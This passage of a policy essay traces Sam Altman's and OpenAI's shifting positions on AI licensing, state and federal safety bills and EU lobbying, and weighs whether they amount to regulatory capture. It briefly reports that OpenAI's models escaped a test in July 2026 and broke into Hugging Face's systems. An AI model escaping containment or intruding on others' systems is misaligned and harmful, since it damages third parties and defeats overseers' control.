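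François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, had predicted something like this in November 2023. He wrote that limits on computation "won't age well", comparing them to limits on the number of transistors in electronics (quoted in Willison, 2023). Altman had also foreseen the problem, telling Ossoff that the compute threshold would have to change and might fall as developers found more efficient algorithms. But lowering it sixfold every year would keep it at the same level of capability, so it would reach small developers just as a capability threshold would. Regulators could instead raise it to follow the leading companies. That would protect small firms, but a model would no longer be regulated once it was no longer among the best, even though it could still help someone make a virus.

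### Sparing small firms by law

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses, which could avoid part of this difficulty. A company's size is easier to establish than a model's abilities, and better algorithms do not reduce it.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets one threshold for computing power and another for revenue. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish certain information when they release such a model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Only developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.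 These companies face fines of up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 does not require anyone to obtain a licence.

The revenue threshold largely addresses the complaint about fixed costs. A start-up with revenue of $10 million is exempt from the heavier duties even if it trains an enormous model, and a small open-source project will normally have no duties. Lawmakers could therefore keep Altman's promise to small companies.

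The compute threshold has held up less well. The statute counts all the operations used to train a model, including those used to refine it after its first training. If Kaplan counts the same way, some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 are not "frontier models" under California law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but legislators would have to adopt them.

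Open-weight models remain the hardest case. Under SB 53, a large company that publishes one above the compute threshold must describe the risks, but the state cannot stop the release. A small laboratory can publish a dangerous model below the threshold without telling the state anything. If Altman's "different framework" required that laboratory to pass a safety test before release, the laboratory would need the government's permission after all. Without such a test, anyone could be able to download a free model a few years later with the same abilities that had justified licensing OpenAI.

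## What Altman and OpenAI sought from governments afterwards

If Altman asked for licences to keep competitors out, we would expect OpenAI to have kept pressing for strict ones, especially when legislators had a real bill in front of them. If OpenAI wanted weak rules and a good reputation, we would expect it to have praised regulation in general and resisted each binding proposal. If Altman meant what he told the Senate, we would expect OpenAI to have accepted some rules that slowed it down or cost it money, though he could sincerely have changed his mind about which rules work. These predictions overlap, because a company with honest doubts about a bill may write the same letter as a company that wants no bill at all. It therefore helps to check whether OpenAI's reasons stayed the same from one bill to the next.

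### Lobbying in Brussels

OpenAI was lobbying in Europe before Altman testified to the Senate. Three of its employees met European Commission officials in June 2022 to discuss the draft AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, and that September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper. Perrigo (2023) made the white paper public a month after the hearing, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

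The draft reserved its strictest duties, such as human oversight, for "high-risk" systems. OpenAI argued that general-purpose models should not be classified as high-risk by default. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote, though it acknowledged that customers could use the model in high-risk ways. It asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classified as high-risk any system whose output could pass for human work, and to let developers make urgent safety fixes before undergoing a long official assessment. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to shift the regulatory burden from the developers of general-purpose models to the companies that apply them, which are often smaller.

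OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and put powerful general models in a separate category, where the duties were fewer but still included risk assessments. OpenAI said it had supported the new category and had sent its comments because policymakers asked for them. In May 2023, the month of his Senate testimony, Altman had told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, but he then withdrew the threat.

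None of this contradicts what Altman told the Senate, since he had said that the models of 2023 did not need a licence. But Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, noticed that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures in the white paper yet did not want the law to make them compulsory. A company trying to burden its competitors would have wanted such a requirement, because it was already paying for the measures and its competitors might not have been.

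### A California bill for expensive models

California's SB 1047 came closer to what Altman had described. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill*, it would have applied to AI systems that cost more than $100 million to develop. That threshold would have spared almost every start-up. Developers would not have needed a licence, but they would have had to test for catastrophic risks before release and be able to shut a dangerous system down.

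OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August to its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were national security matters, which federal agencies understood best. He argued that states would compete with those agencies for scarce experts, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive companies out of California.

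Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. That is nearly right, though Kwon did object to giving enforcement to California's attorney general and a new state board. He did not say that any of the safety duties was mistaken.

Preferring federal law is reasonable if a federal law is coming. Kwon named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. They would have backed the government's new AI Safety Institute, given more researchers access to computing and other resources, and paid for AI education. As he described them, none would have required OpenAI to do anything. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, and Congress passed no substitute.

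The second of the three predictions fits this episode best. The letter is only weak evidence against the first, because a law that spared small companies would have done little to keep them out.

### "Disastrous"

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, asked how harmful it would be for America to create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous."

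Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarises Altman's answer to Cruz as a rejection of proposals that developers vet their systems before release. Cruz had asked about something narrower, government approval, and had called it heavy-handed in his question. A developer can vet a model without seeking that approval. Still, Altman did not question the wording, and two years earlier he had wanted an agency to license developers and set tests that a model must pass before release, which is hard to describe as anything but prior approval.

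Altman said that if rules held American companies back, people would use a better product from somewhere else. He told Eric Schmitt of Missouri that OpenAI's new features often reached the European Union months late because of the process there. When Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no and that "some policy is good", but added that he had become "more afraid that it could go too far" as he learned more about how the world works. He wanted the industry to settle technical standards first and was content for a government body to adopt them afterwards.

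Altman may have changed his mind. But he largely agreed with his questioners both in 2023, when several senators wanted an agency, and in 2025, when Cruz wanted as little regulation as possible. The record would look much the same whether OpenAI was learning from experience or adjusting to whoever held power.

At the same hearing, Ted Budd of North Carolina raised the popularity of Chinese open models such as DeepSeek. Altman promised an open model that summer "because we want people to build on the US stack", meaning American chips, models and applications. In August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. After that, a licence that ruled out open release would have hurt OpenAI too. But OpenAI kept its strongest models closed, and in a 2022 email to his board Altman had treated giving a model away as a way to discourage new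 competitors. The release is good evidence that OpenAI no longer thought open models unwise in general, but weaker evidence about its attitude towards rivals.

### Testing without permission

In June 2026 Altman urged Congress to reject any requirement for federal approval before a model's release, according to unnamed people familiar with his message cited in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). He wanted more money for testing at the Commerce Department and more government scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. Days earlier, President Trump had signed an order asking companies to voluntarily hand over models for up to 30 days of testing before full release.

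Altman was therefore keeping the testing from his 2023 proposal but dropping the power to act on the results. Better-funded testers would still have been useful because they would have given the government scientists of its own. In 2023 Senator Blumenthal had feared that companies would outwit an agency without them.

A month later Altman proposed a scheme that looks more like licensing. In *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع*, the Arabic version of an article for the *Financial Times*, Altman (2026) suggests a US-led international forum that would set safety standards and publish impartial analysis of what models can do. Countries would join by following its rules. Companies in those countries would undergo regular audits and certification, which would give them dependable access to advanced systems. Altman compares the idea to aviation safety standards, global financial rules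 and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and writes that elected governments, not AI laboratories, should make the laws.

Staying outside the forum would mean losing access to frontier models. OpenAI and a few other companies supply those models, so the forum would exert pressure mainly through their products. Altman says he wants to prevent a concentration of power, but such a scheme could also tie countries to American suppliers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares his plan with those of two rivals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency with the power to block releases from its first day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, with reviews that began as voluntary and might become compulsory. By the summer of 2026, Amodei's proposal was the closest to Altman's original licence.

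### Massachusetts, and then a change of course

In July 2026 OpenAI endorsed a Massachusetts frontier safety bill that was weaker than a version Anthropic had backed weeks before. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, OpenAI's preferred bill lacked independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, public reports of the findings, and power for the state attorney general to sue companies that did not comply.

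The state Senate then passed a stricter version that would require a test every 120 days. According to CFi.CN's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), a Chinese news summary, the bill would cover only laboratories with yearly revenue above $500 million, and the state could not use the results to halt development. OpenAI objected that such frequent reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could help defend against attacks. It preferred a yearly audit, as in Illinois.

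The delay is a fair concern, but the two reviews also examine different things. An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a laboratory follows its own safety rules, while the Massachusetts evaluators would judge whether the model itself could cause a disaster, such as one that killed or injured more than 50 people. The Massachusetts plan is closer to what Altman asked for in 2023, which was outside experts who could say whether a model met set thresholds.

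OpenAI's position shifted again after July, when its own models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, the transparency law it had opposed a year earlier (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to protect the models better against intruders throughout development. It now favoured "reverse federalism", in which compatible state laws become the basis of a national one (Syzov, 2026, *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*). Two years earlier, Kwon had opposed SB 1047 mainly because of the prospect of separate state laws.

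In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). If companies ran their own gates, the rule would require little more than careful testing, but if a regulator ran them, it would amount to the approval requirement that Altman had asked Congress to reject in June.

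The company also supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. This was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Altman had recommended such audits to the Senate more than three years earlier.

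On 14 September Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework but wrote that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation". Amodei had asked for the exemption so that competing laboratories could lawfully agree to slow down. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that OpenAI had begun writing a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough, before any training run that it expected to increase capability significantly. This is the sort of burden that the third prediction calls for, but OpenAI can drop it whenever it likes, and it made the promise after an embarrassing failure, when Congress was considering rules anyway.

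### Rules against open models

The charge of regulatory capture returned in 2026, this time over closer scrutiny of open-weight models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics said this scrutiny could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release such models. Writing from the left in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

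An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese open-weight models showed that the United States needed a national framework for evaluating new models quickly, and were "not an argument against openness". The company had not explained how open models would fit into that framework.

OpenAI has also warned about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It has an obvious interest in the issue, since others may use its models this way to build cheaper competitors. Advocates of open models fear that governments that treat distillation as theft will also restrict models built independently. Such restrictions could shut out rivals more effectively than the licence Altman proposed in 2023, though OpenAI's warning is well short of a request for a ban.

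In October, Altman told Politico that some people thought AI was so dangerous that one laboratory should hold it and share the gains. He called this "a completely unacceptable trade-off" and said that he and Anthropic still differed significantly over rules. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company's proposals covered only frontier models, according to *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”* (Stanciuc, 2026). Altman had also told his own critics in 2023 that his proposals covered only frontier models.

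### No licence, and a voluntary accord

As of early December 2026, no American law requires a licence to build or release a frontier model. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, Altman said that after his 2023 testimony he had expected Congress to act. The government reviews some models before release, with access for up to 30 days, but companies take part voluntarily. Altman said OpenAI "of course did it" for its Astra model.

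Although review is voluntary, Washington intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to new models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's. The White House does not plan to publish its framework for reviews. Leading companies can learn the rules by taking part, but a newcomer cannot read them in advance, which gives incumbents an advantage even if none of them asked for it.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with no licensing requirement. Under the licensing system Altman proposed in 2023, audits would have been compulsory and a company that broke the safety standards could have lost its licence.

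### Capture through weak rules

In 2024 Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked experts how capture might happen in American AI policy. In January and February of that year they held 17 interviews, four of them in Europe, with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. The experts named these six most often.

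| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing the flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' deference to expertise or fame | 7 |
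| Media capture | Influencing policy through the press | 7 |

The counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how well it works, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. The more useful finding is that most of the experts worried that capture would produce weak rules or none. A developer can gain from that just as it can from a barrier to entry, because it avoids the cost of safety work while the public bears the risk. Only three experts discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that talk of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Altman had told Senator Booker much the same thing.

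Another expert suggested that a large company could combine the two forms of capture by asking the government to turn the company's existing practices into law. The company would then pay nothing extra, while its competitors would have to catch up. OpenAI declined to do this in Brussels in 2022. Its requests of August and September 2026 fit the pattern better, because by then it was writing safety cases and submitting models for review. But those requests would also have made the public safer if the practices were effective.

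Several of these channels of influence appear in OpenAI's record. Its white paper and Altman's visits to Washington were advocacy, and his *Financial Times* article was an attempt to set the agenda. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave him status by interviewing him in front of ministers from the G20 countries. But Wei and colleagues count a policy as captured only if it harms the public interest and resulted from industry influence. Most of their experts did not think American policy had been captured.

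OpenAI tried to influence the outcome of SB 1047, but so did members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, who opposed the bill for their own reasons. The European case is stronger because lawmakers made changes OpenAI had requested. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, who reviewed the white paper for Perrigo, said, "They got what they asked for." But larger companies had lobbied in the same direction, and the Parliament's text still placed duties on OpenAI.

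Massachusetts has not yet decided the matter. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that the Senate put the testing requirement into a larger economic bill, which negotiators from both chambers have had since 30 July. The bill will lapse unless they agree and both chambers pass it by 5 January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have both lobbied over the text. If the requirement is dropped, OpenAI will have got what it wanted, but that alone won't prove its lobbying was the cause, because the House version never contained any rules on frontier AI.
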